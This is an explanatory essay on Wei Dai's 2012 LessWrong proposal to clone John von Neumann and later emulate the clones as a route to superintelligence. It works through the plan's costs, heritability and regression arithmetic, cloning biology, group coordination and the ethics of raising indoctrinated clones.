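# Wei Dai's "Modest Superintelligences": cloning von Neumann as a route to superintelligence

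## What did Wei Dai propose, and why?

Wei Dai uses "modest superintelligence" to mean a superhuman entity that people could build without first building a self-improving AI. He introduced the term in 2012 in *Modest Superintelligences*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post sketched a plan in which a nation would first clone the mathematician John von Neumann on a large scale and raise the clones to work together. The clones would then look for a way to run von Neumann's mind as software. Finally, the software copies would produce more and faster copies.

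Wei Dai is a computer engineer and cryptographer, known outside LessWrong for "b-money", a 1998 design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form and worked on the atomic bomb. Most computers still follow a design that bears his name. His colleagues, many of them famous scientists, told stories for decades about how fast he thought, which partly explains why people who propose copying a genius so often choose him.

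### The ideas the post takes for granted

Wei Dai wrote for readers who already used "the Singularity" to mean the period when greater-than-human intelligence comes to decide the future, and "a positive Singularity" to mean one that turns out well by human standards. Many of them expected the Singularity to arrive through an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. An AI that is good enough at designing AI improves itself, the improved version does the next round of design better, and each improvement speeds up the one after it. This loop is also called "recursive self-improvement."

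Friendly AI (FAI) means a superintelligent AI that shares human values. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) described the usual plan, which was to give an AI human goals before it grows too capable to control. According to the paper, this is difficult because human values are complex and nobody knows how to specify them. Wei Dai opened his post by saying that he was sceptical about trying to build FAI, but he was not sceptical about trying to steer the Singularity by some other means.

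The other method uses whole brain emulation (WBE), which means running a detailed copy of a particular person's brain as software. Nobody can do this yet, but if it worked, the emulation would think as the original person did, and its owner could duplicate it like any other file or run it faster on better hardware.

Wei Dai wanted a superintelligence partly to prevent a danger created by cheap copying of minds. If many competing owners can each copy a skilled worker for the price of a computer, they will keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. Wages then fall until they just cover the running costs, and nearly every mind lives at subsistence. This outcome is called Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. The economist Robin Hanson had described an emulation economy of this kind, and Wei Dai cited Hanson's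 scenario in the comments as the likely result of an open race to build emulations.

### A lower bound

The post answers a particular kind of doubter. Some people think an intelligence explosion improbable and conclude that there is little point in trying to influence the Singularity. *Why AI may not foom*, another LessWrong post, gives the flavour of the doubt. Its author argued that a self-improving AI might improve smoothly: if it were only as capable as all the world's AI researchers together, it would make progress at their pace and take decades to double its intelligence. (That author still thought the danger of a sudden takeover worth worrying about, so the doubt does not force the conclusion.)

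Wei Dai granted, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and asked what an organisation could still achieve. He argued that it could still work towards superintelligences strong enough to take over the universe, and so prevent both the Malthusian outcome and threats to humanity's survival. Building them would not require fast self-improvement or "other questionable assumptions about the nature of intelligence". Von Neumann's existence shows that people of his ability are possible, and the rest of the plan is to produce a great many of them and, later, to run them faster.

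Let *p* be the probability that an intelligence explosion is possible, *A* the good that strategic work would do if it is, and *B* the good it would do if it is not. The expected value of the work is then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The doubter takes *p* to be small and *B* to be zero, so the expected value is close to zero. Wei Dai disputed the value of *B*, not *p*. If modest superintelligences are possible, *B* is greater than zero, and the work has that value even if *p* is zero. This is what he meant by "a lower bound on the benefits" of such an organisation. He added in the comments that the plan would also help if an explosion is possible, since a country far ahead of its rivals would have time to do the research that FAI requires.

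He never estimated *B*, which depends on whether the clones would succeed, whether lobbying would make a government more likely to raise them, and whether that government would then use them well. If it used them badly, *B* could be negative. One commenter wondered whether the clones might build a future around their own values and leave out everyone else's. Wei Dai has a partial defence, because he recommended the plan only "if no better strategic options come along", and an option one can decline cannot be worth less than nothing. But that holds only if the organisation can tell a good version of the project from a bad one before it starts lobbying.

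The second stage also assumes that software can reproduce a mind, so the plan will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Wei Dai partly allowed for this doubt by writing "or equivalent" after each mention of emulations, so that the clones could pursue another technology if a better one turned up.

### The three stages

He numbered the stages MSI-1 to MSI-3 and called the historical von Neumann MSI-0. Some copies of the post have lost their superscripts and print the head counts 10⁵, 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ as "105", "1010" and "1020".

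| Stage | Members | Speed of thought | Person-years of work per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-1 | 10⁵ biological clones | human | 10⁵ |
| MSI-2 | 10¹⁰ emulations | 10 times human | 10¹¹ |
| MSI-3 | 10²⁰ emulations | 1,000 times human | 10²³ |

The last column is simple multiplication, and it makes the large assumption that the work of so many minds adds up. MSI-2 would have more members than the Earth had people in 2012, and MSI-3 would have about fourteen billion members for each person then alive. "Modest" describes what the plan assumes about intelligence, not the size of the result.

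The clones of MSI-1 would be "highly educated and indoctrinated from birth to work collaboratively towards some goal", such as creating MSI-2 or something equivalent. The post specifies only cloned people "of von Neumann-level intelligence", but in the comments Wei Dai spoke of clones of a single person. He expected a shared genome and a similar upbringing to give them similar values, which would reduce some of the difficulty large groups have in working together. One reader objected to "indoctrinated" and found the description of MSI-1 totalitarian. Wei Dai replied that the reader would be surprised by his plans for MSI-2, where emulation would allow new "institutional controls" to keep the group coherent and rational. MSI-3 would have more advanced controls, which he left for its predecessors to invent.

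Von Neumann died in 1957, long before anyone could scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it, so the "emulations of von Neumann" in the later stages would have to be emulations of one or more of the clones. Dai doesn't address this in the post, but it may be an advantage, since the project could wait until the clones were grown and scan the most able.

Wei Dai saw cloning as a means and was willing to drop it. He guessed that 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person would achieve much more than the 10,000 most intelligent people, because ability falls off steeply below the top. If that guess was wrong, he wrote, he would be happy with an "MSI-0.9" that hired the 10,000 most intelligent people to work on the second stage. Commenters suggested embryo selection (choosing among IVF embryos by genetic prediction) as a more practical route. The 2012 post does not mention it, though Wei Dai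 had named it alongside cloning in a 2011 post.

### What it would cost

Wei Dai put the cost of MSI-1 at about $100 billion, "assuming $10 million for each clone". But at that price, $100 billion pays for only 10,000 clones, and the proposed 100,000 would cost $1 trillion.

In the comments, Wei Dai and several readers refer to 10,000 copies, while one commenter, discussing genetics, refers to 100,000. Perhaps the post originally said 10⁴ and Wei Dai later raised the number without changing the budget, which would explain the mismatch. Since this is a guess, it seems safest to give both totals.

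He offered three comparisons to show that a government could afford the project.

- The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion in the money of its day, or somewhere between $100 billion and $200 billion in 2012 dollars, depending on the price index and on what one counts. The comparison is fair for 10,000 clones. The larger project would cost as much as five to ten Apollos.
- He gave $100 billion as about 0.25% of annual gross world product, which implies a world economy of $40 trillion. The true figure for 2012 was nearer $75 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share was about 0.13%, and Wei Dai had overstated the burden. For $1 trillion the share is about 1.3%.
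- Apple, he noted, had a market value of $561 billion and an annual profit of $25 billion. The smaller project would thus take four years of Apple's profits and the larger one forty.

Even the larger total, $1 trillion, is within the reach of a rich country. Spread over the twenty years or so it takes to raise a child, it comes to $50 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States spent on defence in 2012. That allows $500,000 a year for each child, which would buy a very good education. The budget leaves out the cost of learning to clone people. A commenter pointed out that nobody could do so, and that the methods used on animals would cause many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success.

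Wei Dai thought the money would buy a nation "a reasonable chance of obtaining an insurmountable lead" in whichever technologies end up driving the Singularity. A narrow lead would not be enough, since without an intelligence explosion the leader cannot quickly widen it. He concluded that lobbying a government to build MSI-1, or to build it with good aims, was the least that a "Singularitarian organization" could do. The obvious candidate at the time was the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

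### The same idea, turned on the critics

Wei Dai soon found a second use for modest superintelligences. In *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, published on 12 April 2012, he complained that the phrase "AI risk" brings to mind a small chance of a sudden catastrophe, which lets AI researchers feel that their work is harmless as long as they are unlikely to destroy the Earth in the near future. He restated the problem as how humanity can build, or become, a superintelligence that shares its values. Because this looks very hard, he argued, any AI progress that brings the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem does harm, even if the progress is gradual.

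On this view, much of the usual debate is irrelevant, including whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Wei Dai wrote that a critic would instead have to argue that no superintelligence is possible, "not even a modest one"; that the future will turn out close to the best possible if everyone just pursues their own research; or that people do not care much about the far future and distant strangers. When a reader objected that someone might believe superintelligence cannot arise quickly, Wei Dai asked whether that left humanity powerless to prevent the default outcome, and referred back to the earlier post.

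To rebut the critic, the second post needs only to show that a modest superintelligence is possible, whereas using it as a lower bound for strategic work, as the first post did, also requires that a government could afford it and would use it well. The idea's implications also differ between the posts. In the first it was a source of hope for people who do not believe in an intelligence explosion, but in the second it removes their reason to relax, because a superintelligence that arrives slowly can still have the wrong values.

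In the comments, Wei Dai suggested ways to slow AI progress somewhat, though he did not expect to stop it. He proposed persuading promising young researchers to choose other careers, taking the argument to funding agencies, and hiring some researchers to continue in secret so that their results stayed out of the public domain. He had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his own decision theory, though he would have liked to see his name in print.

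### Earlier proposals to copy exceptional people

The wish to clone a genius is much older than LessWrong. Christina Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that the geneticist Hermann Muller expressed it before the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who often gets the credit. In 1957 Muller, a Nobel laureate and lifelong eugenicist, told a symposium in New York that people would one day replace the nucleus of a human egg with one from a person "chosen on the evidence of the life he or she had led". Two years later he argued that society would gain enormously from multiplying people like Einstein, Pasteur or Lincoln. Brandt also records that critics in West Germany saw such visions as a continuation of Nazi eugenics.

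In a paper for a 1962 London symposium, published in the Ciba Foundation's *Man and his Future* (1963), Haldane suggested that clones of "persons of attested ability" might raise human achievement dramatically. He thought that exceptional people often have unhappy childhoods because parents and teachers try to make them ordinary, so a great mathematician or poet might best spend the years after 55 educating his or her own clones. Mittwoch explains in *Clone* (2002) that the word had until then been used mostly for plants, micro-organisms and cell cultures. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, argued for clonal reproduction to his fellow biologists in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution* (1966), published in *The American Naturalist*.

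These men wanted more great individuals, each free to do great things, and none of them was trying to win a race. Wei Dai wanted many thousands of copies of one person, all trained for a single task. The science writer Razib Khan came closer to Wei Dai's method in *Cloning the mentat*, a short piece for *Discover* magazine, which also proposed copying von Neumann in enormous numbers. But his purpose was more conservative, because he thought a complex civilisation needs genius just to keep going.

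Khan gave another reason to make many copies. Chance probably played a part in von Neumann's brilliance, so a single clone might lack it. Haldane had seen the same problem, remarking that clones of the poet Arthur Rimbaud might show no gift for poetry and end up as "second-rate empire builders".

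## Would cloned or selected children be as able as von Neumann?

Cloned or selected children would almost certainly be less able than von Neumann on average. Donald Hobson, a commenter on *Modest Superintelligences*, reasoned that if intelligence is 50% genetic and von Neumann was one in a billion, his clones will be about one in 500. Wei Dai found this interesting and asked whether anyone could check the math.

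Hobson's "50% genetic" presumably refers to a heritability of 0.5. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. A heritability of 0.5 does not mean that half of von Neumann's intelligence came from his genes, but it does help predict how closely a clone would resemble him. A one-in-a-billion person probably had both unusual genes and unusual luck (in upbringing, health and accidents of brain development). A clone would have the same genes but probably not the same luck. This leads to regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme person's relatives or clones to be less extreme on average.

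### Working the example

Suppose ability is the sum of a genetic part and a part due to everything else, and the two are independent and each follow a bell curve. If the heritability is *r* and the original person is *P* standard deviations (SDs) above the population average, a clone's expected score is *r* × *P* SDs above average, and the clone's actual score varies around that with an SD of √(1 − *r*²).

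One in a billion corresponds to *P* = 6, or an IQ of 190 on the usual scale, where an SD is 15 points.

| Heritability | Average clone | Rarity of that score | Clones at +6 SD or above, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +2.4 SD (IQ 136) | 1 in 120 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | +3.0 SD (IQ 145) | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 0.6 | +3.6 SD (IQ 154) | 1 in 6,300 | 13 |
| 0.8 | +4.8 SD (IQ 172) | 1 in 1.3 million | 230 |

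Hobson's one in 500 was therefore about right, but the choice of heritability makes a large difference. In a country of 320 million people, roughly 430,000 already score +3 SD or more, so 100,000 clones averaging +3 SD would add only about 12% to their number. If the clones averaged +4.8 SD instead, about 50,000 of them would score at least that high, compared with only about 250 people in the existing population.

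The last column gives expected values, and a real project's results could differ greatly from them because all the clones share one genotype, and nobody would know in advance how much of von Neumann's ability it explains. At a heritability of 0.5, the group's average IQ is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way. If the genotype is exactly as good as expected, only about one clone in 100,000 reaches +6 SD. The expected rate is higher, at three in 10,000, because the genotype might be better than that, in which case many clones would do well.

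Wei Dai also asked what would happen if the clones had the best upbringing $10 million each could buy. In this model, moving every clone up by one SD on the non-genetic part of IQ would add about 11 points at a heritability of 0.5, and about 7 at 0.8. But nobody knows how much of the non-genetic part money can influence. Some of it is probably chance in brain development, which a good school can't control.

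### Two calculations that went wrong

Commenters who tried to check Hobson's figure disagreed at first. One supported it, putting the median clone at about one in 750. Another calculated that a person at +6 SD on the trait would typically be at +4.24 SD on its genetic component, or one in 90,000, and took this to be the clones' level. Someone replied that the genetic component varies less than the trait does, so a person at +4.24 SD on that component, with average luck, would be at only +3 SD on the trait. The second commenter agreed.

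Both numbers describe the same genes in different units. The genetic component has an SD of √*r*, so a genetic contribution of *r* × *P* on the trait's scale equals √*r* × *P* on the component's own scale. In Hobson's example, these values are 3 and 4.24.

(The commenter who supported Hobson's figure also expected about a hundred of 100,000 clones to surpass von Neumann. That fits a spread of a full SD around the clones' average; with the correct spread of 0.87, the expected number is 27.)

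The same confusion seems to have returned in 2021, in the comments on *Taking Clones Seriously*. This LessWrong post urged a funder to investigate whether cloning outstanding people was a good idea, including what it would cost and what the clones might achieve, but did not recommend doing it. The post started from a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that something might go right if there were ten more of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

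Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on genetics and AI, replied that if von Neumann was at +5 SD and IQ is 80% heritable, his clones would average +4.47 SD and about 12% of them would match him. But 4.47 is 5 × √0.8, which is his expected position in standard deviations of the genetic component, not of IQ. In the same comment, Gwern said that an 80% heritable trait "deflates towards the mean by 20%", which gives an average of +4.0 SD. With that average and the correct spread, about 5% of the clones would match him.

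Gwern's simulation code in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* also multiplies by the square root of heritability, and its output suggests an error. The program clones a whole population many times over, and the clones' SD is 0.77, compared with 1 in the original population. Cloning everyone leaves the mix of genes and the mix of luck unchanged, so the SD should stay at 1.

The correction weakens Gwern's case but doesn't defeat it. He had estimated that about 1,200 Americans are at +4.47 SD, so more clones than that would at least double the number of such people. About 10,000 are at +4.0 SD, so doubling their number would take about eight times as many clones. Wei Dai's 100,000 would still be more than enough.

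### How heritable is intelligence?

Twin studies give the high estimates of heritability. They compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half, and attribute the extra resemblance of identical twins to genes. van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, put the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8, citing twin studies and studies of how much DNA siblings happen to share. *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status* (2026) estimated 0.75 from a sample of German twins in their twenties. Heritability rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.6 in adulthood, according to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (2026), so the managers of a cloning project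 could learn little by testing toddlers.

Methods that work directly from DNA give lower estimates of heritability. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They compared people who were not close relatives to measure how much those with slightly more similar DNA also resembled each other in 34 traits. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they estimated a heritability of 0.33. Comparing relatives in the same database gave 0.41. They also found that genetic differences between regions of Britain inflated the uncorrected estimates, because people in different places differ in both ancestry and circumstances.

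The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies overestimate heritability by roughly a factor of two. Two methods that use the random shuffling of genes within families, and so mostly avoid mistaking the effects of family environment for genetic ones, give an average heritability of about 30% across many traits. Twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%. Gusev thinks the difference arises because twin researchers mistake environmental resemblance for genetic resemblance. The largest recent within-family study did not include intelligence, so his argument about intelligence rests partly on analogy with other traits.

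One reply to Gusev is that the test was unreliable. Biobank participants took a quiz of 13 or 14 questions, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.6. This noise is not heritable, so it lowers the heritability estimate. Scott Alexander reports in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that correcting for it raises the heritability of IQ to about 55%. (Dividing the whole-genome estimate of 0.33 by a reliability of 0.61 gives 0.54; the estimate from relatives becomes 0.66.) This correction seems right for von Neumann, since people judge him by his life's work, not a short quiz. But as Alexander notes, the study's estimates for blood counts and other physical traits also fell well below twin estimates, which a poor IQ test cannot explain.

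Part of the dispute may be about definitions. *Heritability* (2026) notes that twin and DNA methods rest on different statistical models and may estimate different quantities. The whole-genome estimate counts only additive effects, where a variant contributes the same amount regardless of a person's other variants. A clone also inherits every combination of variants, so any effects of those combinations would make clones more alike than that estimate implies. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* suggests that such effects may be large for body mass index, where twin heritability is about 0.7 and the whole-genome figure about 0.3, but Gwern is fairly confident that such effects are unimportant for IQ.

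A range of 0.55 to 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for clones, though lower values are possible. At 0.55, the average clone of a +6 SD person would be at +3.3 SD, or about one in 2,000, and six in 10,000 clones would equal the original. Most of the clones would be very clever, but good universities already have a number of people like them.

### What the model leaves out

Von Neumann has no known IQ score. "One in a billion" is a guess based on his achievements and his colleagues' stories. No test can measure ability at that level, because calibrating it would require billions of people. If he was at +5 SD, the average clone would be another 0.5 to 0.8 SD lower for heritabilities between 0.5 and 0.8.

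Von Neumann's family background could raise this estimate. One commenter argued that his genes came from an unusually able family, so the clones should regress towards that family's average rather than the population's. If that average is *m*, the expected score becomes *m* + *r*(*P* − *m*). With *m* at +1 SD and a heritability of 0.5, the clones average +3.5 SD. This adjustment applies only to the extent that the family's advantage was genetic. His father was a rich Budapest banker who hired private tutors, and the clones would not inherit that part of the advantage.

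Heritability estimates also apply to the population and conditions in which they were measured. Researchers measured heritability among people growing up in ordinary homes, but the clones would grow up in a state project unlike anything in the data. Nobody has checked whether the linear relation between original and clone holds at six SDs above the mean.

Wei Dai wanted von Neumann's achievements, for which a high IQ is not enough. Gwern called IQ "the consolation prize", and offered a reason to think that cloning might reproduce genius better than ordinary inheritance does. If great achievement requires intelligence, energy, curiosity and several other traits all at once, then a genius's children, who inherit only half of the genius's genes, will rarely be geniuses, while a clone inherits all of them. Behavioural geneticists call this idea emergenesis.

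Personality research offers some support for emergenesis. *Personality Genomics* reports that common DNA variants explain 5–15% of the variation in personality, whereas Gwern notes that identical twins often correlate above 50%. Interactions between genes could account for the gap, but so could shared environments or rare variants. Nobody has enough pairs of eminent twins to test the idea directly. Emergenesis could also hurt the project as well as help it, because if success needs several traits together, the clones have to be lucky in each of them.

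Interests may not carry over well either. A commenter on *Taking Clones Seriously* guessed that a clone of Christiano would be more likely to care about AI or philanthropy in general than about the narrow area where the two overlap.

### Choosing parents or embryos instead

Another commenter on that post thought cloning was the wrong method, because clones vary less than siblings and anyone looking for rare outcomes should want variation. The commenter preferred a hundred children of two high achievers to a hundred clones of one. Gwern asked who the female von Neumann was, objecting that this plan needs two equally extraordinary parents.

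Under the additive model, with two parents at +6 SD and a heritability of 0.5, about seven children in 10,000 reach +6 SD, compared with three clones in 10,000, so variation does help. If the mother is at +4 SD, only about one child in 10,000 does. She has to be at roughly +5 SD, a level reached by one person in 3.5 million, for the children to match the clones. The threshold is about the same at a heritability of 0.8. Finding and recruiting her would be hard, but not absurd for a project with a $100 billion budget.

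Embryo selection needs no extraordinary parents. A couple goes through IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo, and doctors implant the one with the highest polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. The expected gain over a random embryo is approximately

gain in IQ points = 15 × *i* × √(*R*²/2)

Here *i* is how far the best of *n* embryos lies above their average, in SDs. It is 1.27 for six embryos and 1.54 for ten, and grows slowly after that. *R*² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do.

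A commenter in the 2012 thread estimated that choosing the best of six embryos with near-perfect genetic knowledge would gain 8 to 12 IQ points. The formula gives a similar range, from 8.5 points for an *R*² of 0.4 to 12 for 0.8. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, got 11.5 points for the best of ten, which matches the formula at an *R*² of 0.5. By comparison, von Neumann, at +6 SD, would be 90 points above average. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Larger changes would need several generations of selection, or eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which would supply many more embryos.

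Real predictors are much weaker. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) report in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that the best scores explain up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. At that accuracy, choosing the best of six embryos would gain 4.5 IQ points. But some of the scores' accuracy comes from differences between families, such as wealth, which don't help a couple choose among their own embryos. Lin and colleagues tested the scores on 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins and found that they predict only about half as well within families. This cuts the gain to a little over 2 points.

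van den Berg and colleagues found a smaller loss. In their within-family analysis of the first Biobank test, common variants explained 21% of the variation, against 23% in the population, though the margin of error on the first figure runs from about 3% to 39%. If a predictor captured 20% within families, the best of six would gain 6 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post, credits the company Heliospect with a gain of 3 to 7 points. Seven points from ten embryos would require a score that explains about 18% of the variation and works fully within families, so the top of that range looks optimistic.

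Cloning would be far more powerful if it worked. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern puts its immediate gain at 3 to 4 SDs, or 45 to 60 IQ points, after regression to the mean. Cloning also requires no knowledge of which genes matter.

### Can anyone clone a person?

No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The standard cloning method is to replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell and implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The Scottish team that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 made 277 such embryos and got one lamb.

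Monkeys have proved harder to clone. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques cloned from foetal cells, after implanting embryos in 21 surrogates. Copying a proven genius would require adult cells. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced two live births, and both infants soon died. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived for more than two years. They had made 113 embryos and implanted 11 of them, with healthier placental cells from ordinary embryos, in seven surrogates.

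One birth is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it gives an idea of scale. If humans were like those rhesus monkeys, 100,000 clones would take about 11 million eggs and 700,000 surrogate mothers. Most of the surrogates would never become pregnant, since only two of the seven monkeys did. Egg donors risk a dangerous overreaction to the hormones that stimulate their ovaries. In cattle and sheep, cloned pregnancies often involve abnormal placentas and oversized young, which endanger both mother and young, and many of the newborns die.

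The early steps of cloning do work in people. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them, so a complaint in the 2012 thread that such attempts had been disappointing is out of date. Cloning von Neumann himself would be harder, because cloning needs an intact nucleus and his body has been in a Princeton cemetery since 1957. Scientists might recover his DNA sequence, but they cannot yet build a complete human genome from a sequence and put it in an egg. In practice the project would have to choose a living donor.

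Many countries forbid reproductive cloning. Britain banned it in 2001, and China made implanting a cloned human embryo a crime in 2021. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits cloning humans in the countries that have ratified it, while a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, but several states do, and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. A government that wanted clones could repeal its own ban more easily than it could solve the biological problems. Some countries regulate embryo selection less strictly. American clinics may rank embryos by predicted IQ, though British clinics may test them only for serious medical conditions.

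## Would the clones form a superintelligence and give one nation a lasting lead?

A commenter on *Modest Superintelligences* asked why large numbers of educated people are not already a superintelligence. If the reason is that people coordinate badly, the commenter added, then Wei Dai was ignoring how hard that problem is to solve.

Wei Dai answered first that the clones would coordinate more easily because they would have similar values, and second that almost all of today's educated people are much less intelligent than von Neumann. He argued that productivity falls steeply below the top, citing as evidence that very few people have a "known for" list on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's.

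Other readers thought such groups already existed. Over 10,000 scientists and engineers built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and the Apollo programme put people on the Moon within a decade. One reader was willing to call organisations like these weakly superintelligent, since no individual could do anything comparable. Another made the same case for Apple, which had 60,000 employees and made about $500,000 in annual profit per employee. Someone objected that "superintelligence" should not mean just any powerful entity.

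Wei Dai's definition is stricter than these readers' usage, because it requires the ability to take over the universe, which NASA lacks. The examples still support him a little, since they show that thousands of people with a budget and a fixed goal can do things far beyond any one of them, but they also show that this doesn't require clones.

### Ten thousand copies or the ten thousand best?

Regression to the mean makes Wei Dai's fallback, the "MSI-0.9" of 10,000 hired geniuses, look better than he expected. For heritabilities between 0.55 and 0.8, the average clone of a +6 SD person would be at +3.3 to +4.8 SD. On the same bell curve, the 10,000 most able of the seven billion people alive in 2012 were all above +4.6 SD and averaged +4.9. A recruiter who could identify and hire all of them would therefore get a group with a slightly higher average than the clones, even at a heritability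 of 0.8, and would get it twenty years sooner.

Recruitment would be imperfect because many of the ablest people never had much schooling, tests cannot rank people at that level, and many of those invited would refuse. If the recruiter could search only a billion people, the best 10,000 would average +4.5 SD, which the clones would match at a heritability of 0.75. For groups of 100,000, the recruits would average +4.0 SD, which the clones would match at 0.66. So the fallback looks at least competitive with the main plan. Wei Dai's preference for copying the single ablest person makes more sense for emulations, which, unlike clones, would be exact copies.

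### Dividing the work

Another commenter mentioned *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and the number of pairs who might have to talk to each other grows with the square of the group's size. Ten thousand clones form about 50 million pairs, and 100,000 form about five billion. Organisations cope by splitting into departments, which then need coordinating. Shared values might reduce office politics, but the clones would still have to keep each other informed of what they found.

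Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a share *s* of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, and *n* people can divide the rest perfectly. They finish faster than one person by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If *s* is 5%, the factor can never exceed 20, and going from 10,000 clones to 100,000 adds almost no speed. Emulations that think ten times faster would speed up the sequential steps as well, so this limit applies only partly to Wei Dai's later stages.

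The clones might also make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose they have to judge which method of scanning brains will work, and any two clones' errors correlate at 0.2. Averaging 10,000 of their opinions would then be only about as good as averaging five independent ones. Ordinary experts share errors too, since they read the same journals, but presumably fewer than clones would. Having the clones study different subjects would help with gaps in knowledge, but less with habits of mind that they all share and don't recognise.

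Citation data might show whether big groups are good at producing new ideas. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans reported in *Nature* that large teams develop existing science while small teams disrupt it. They scored each paper with the disruption index

*D* = (*N*F − *N*B) / (*N*F + *N*B + *N*R)

where *N*F counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*B counts those that cite both, and *N*R counts those that cite only the references. A score near +1 means that researchers who use the paper no longer bother with the work it built on.

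Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result is largely an artefact. Large teams cite more references, which gives later papers more chances to cite one of them and so lowers the disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, scores rose with team size. Scores also rose with team size on a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index can hardly detect work that builds on earlier work, which a negative score is meant to indicate, because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had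 positive scores on the new one. When they compared papers with equally long reference lists, they still found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that builds strongly on earlier work.

The reply seems right about the new index. Large teams' papers tend to attract more citations, and a heavily cited paper gets a high score almost automatically. The deletion test also has a problem, since deleting references raises a paper's score and large teams' papers had more references deleted. But the dispute matters less for the clones because neither analysis measures what happens in teams of thousands. Both put all teams of ten or more authors in one group or combine them with smaller teams. A project could also divide 10,000 clones into 2,000 teams of five.

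### Raising people to be loyal

The clones would have to want to do the work. One commenter thought that indoctrinating people very reliably "seems more fantastical than the intelligence enhancement part". The reply was that the indoctrination might not have to be that reliable, and that giving the children Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, a long series of essays on rationality, might work well enough. Someone else suggested raising more children than the project needed and letting those who did not take to the work do other things. Another reader warned about rebellious young men.

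Von Neumann's own life gives some reason to doubt that his clones would work towards a single goal, since he worked in many fields himself. He was born in Budapest, taught in Berlin, moved to Princeton and spent the Second World War designing weapons for the United States, which was at war with Hungary. A government that raised thousands of people like him could reasonably worry that some would move abroad.

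Similar values would not guarantee cooperation either. If two clones each wanted to run the project, their shared ambition would make them rivals. Wei Dai's plan requires the clones to care about the same outcome, which is a much stronger condition than having similar personalities. And if a shared genome and upbringing did make the clones think alike, they might also lose faith in the project together.

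The clones might stay united and still turn against everyone else. One commenter worried about this and asked whether they might implement the "coherent extrapolated volition" of clones only, using Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone replied that this is not necessarily an objection, being unsure whether humanity's extrapolated wishes would be better than von Neumann's. Another reader would have trusted the physicist Richard Feynman with the job. These replies might reassure people who admire the donor, but everyone else would still have no say.

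The reader who found the first stage totalitarian had a point about the children. A state would create thousands of people for a purpose, choose their beliefs, and decide their careers before they were born. They could not consent to any of this, and effective indoctrination would leave them unable to judge it fairly as adults. Many would have no family in the ordinary sense. All would grow up knowing whom they were supposed to equal, and most would fall short. Creating them would also cause miscarriages and leave other children to die young or live with disabilities.

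Parents also bring children up in a faith or push them towards a profession, but those children can leave, and they meet people who disagree. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this freedom a child's "right to an open future". A project that respected this right would have to let its clones quit after spending $10 million on each, and could no longer count on the unity that Wei Dai wanted from them. Letting unwilling clones do other things would make the plan more humane but less certain to succeed.

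### Why Wei Dai wanted a large lead

When a commenter suggested simply raising money and hiring brilliant people, Wei Dai replied that the point was to get an insurmountable lead in emulation technology, and that anything less would "just spur competition" and probably end in Robin Hanson's Malthusian scenario. Without an intelligence explosion to widen it, the lead has to be large from the start.

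Once copying drives emulations' wages down to their running costs, a slightly more productive type can outbid the others for hardware and replace them. Meanwhile, the economy might double every few weeks. Hanson thinks poor emulations could still have lives worth living, so, unlike Wei Dai, he doesn't consider this future a disaster.

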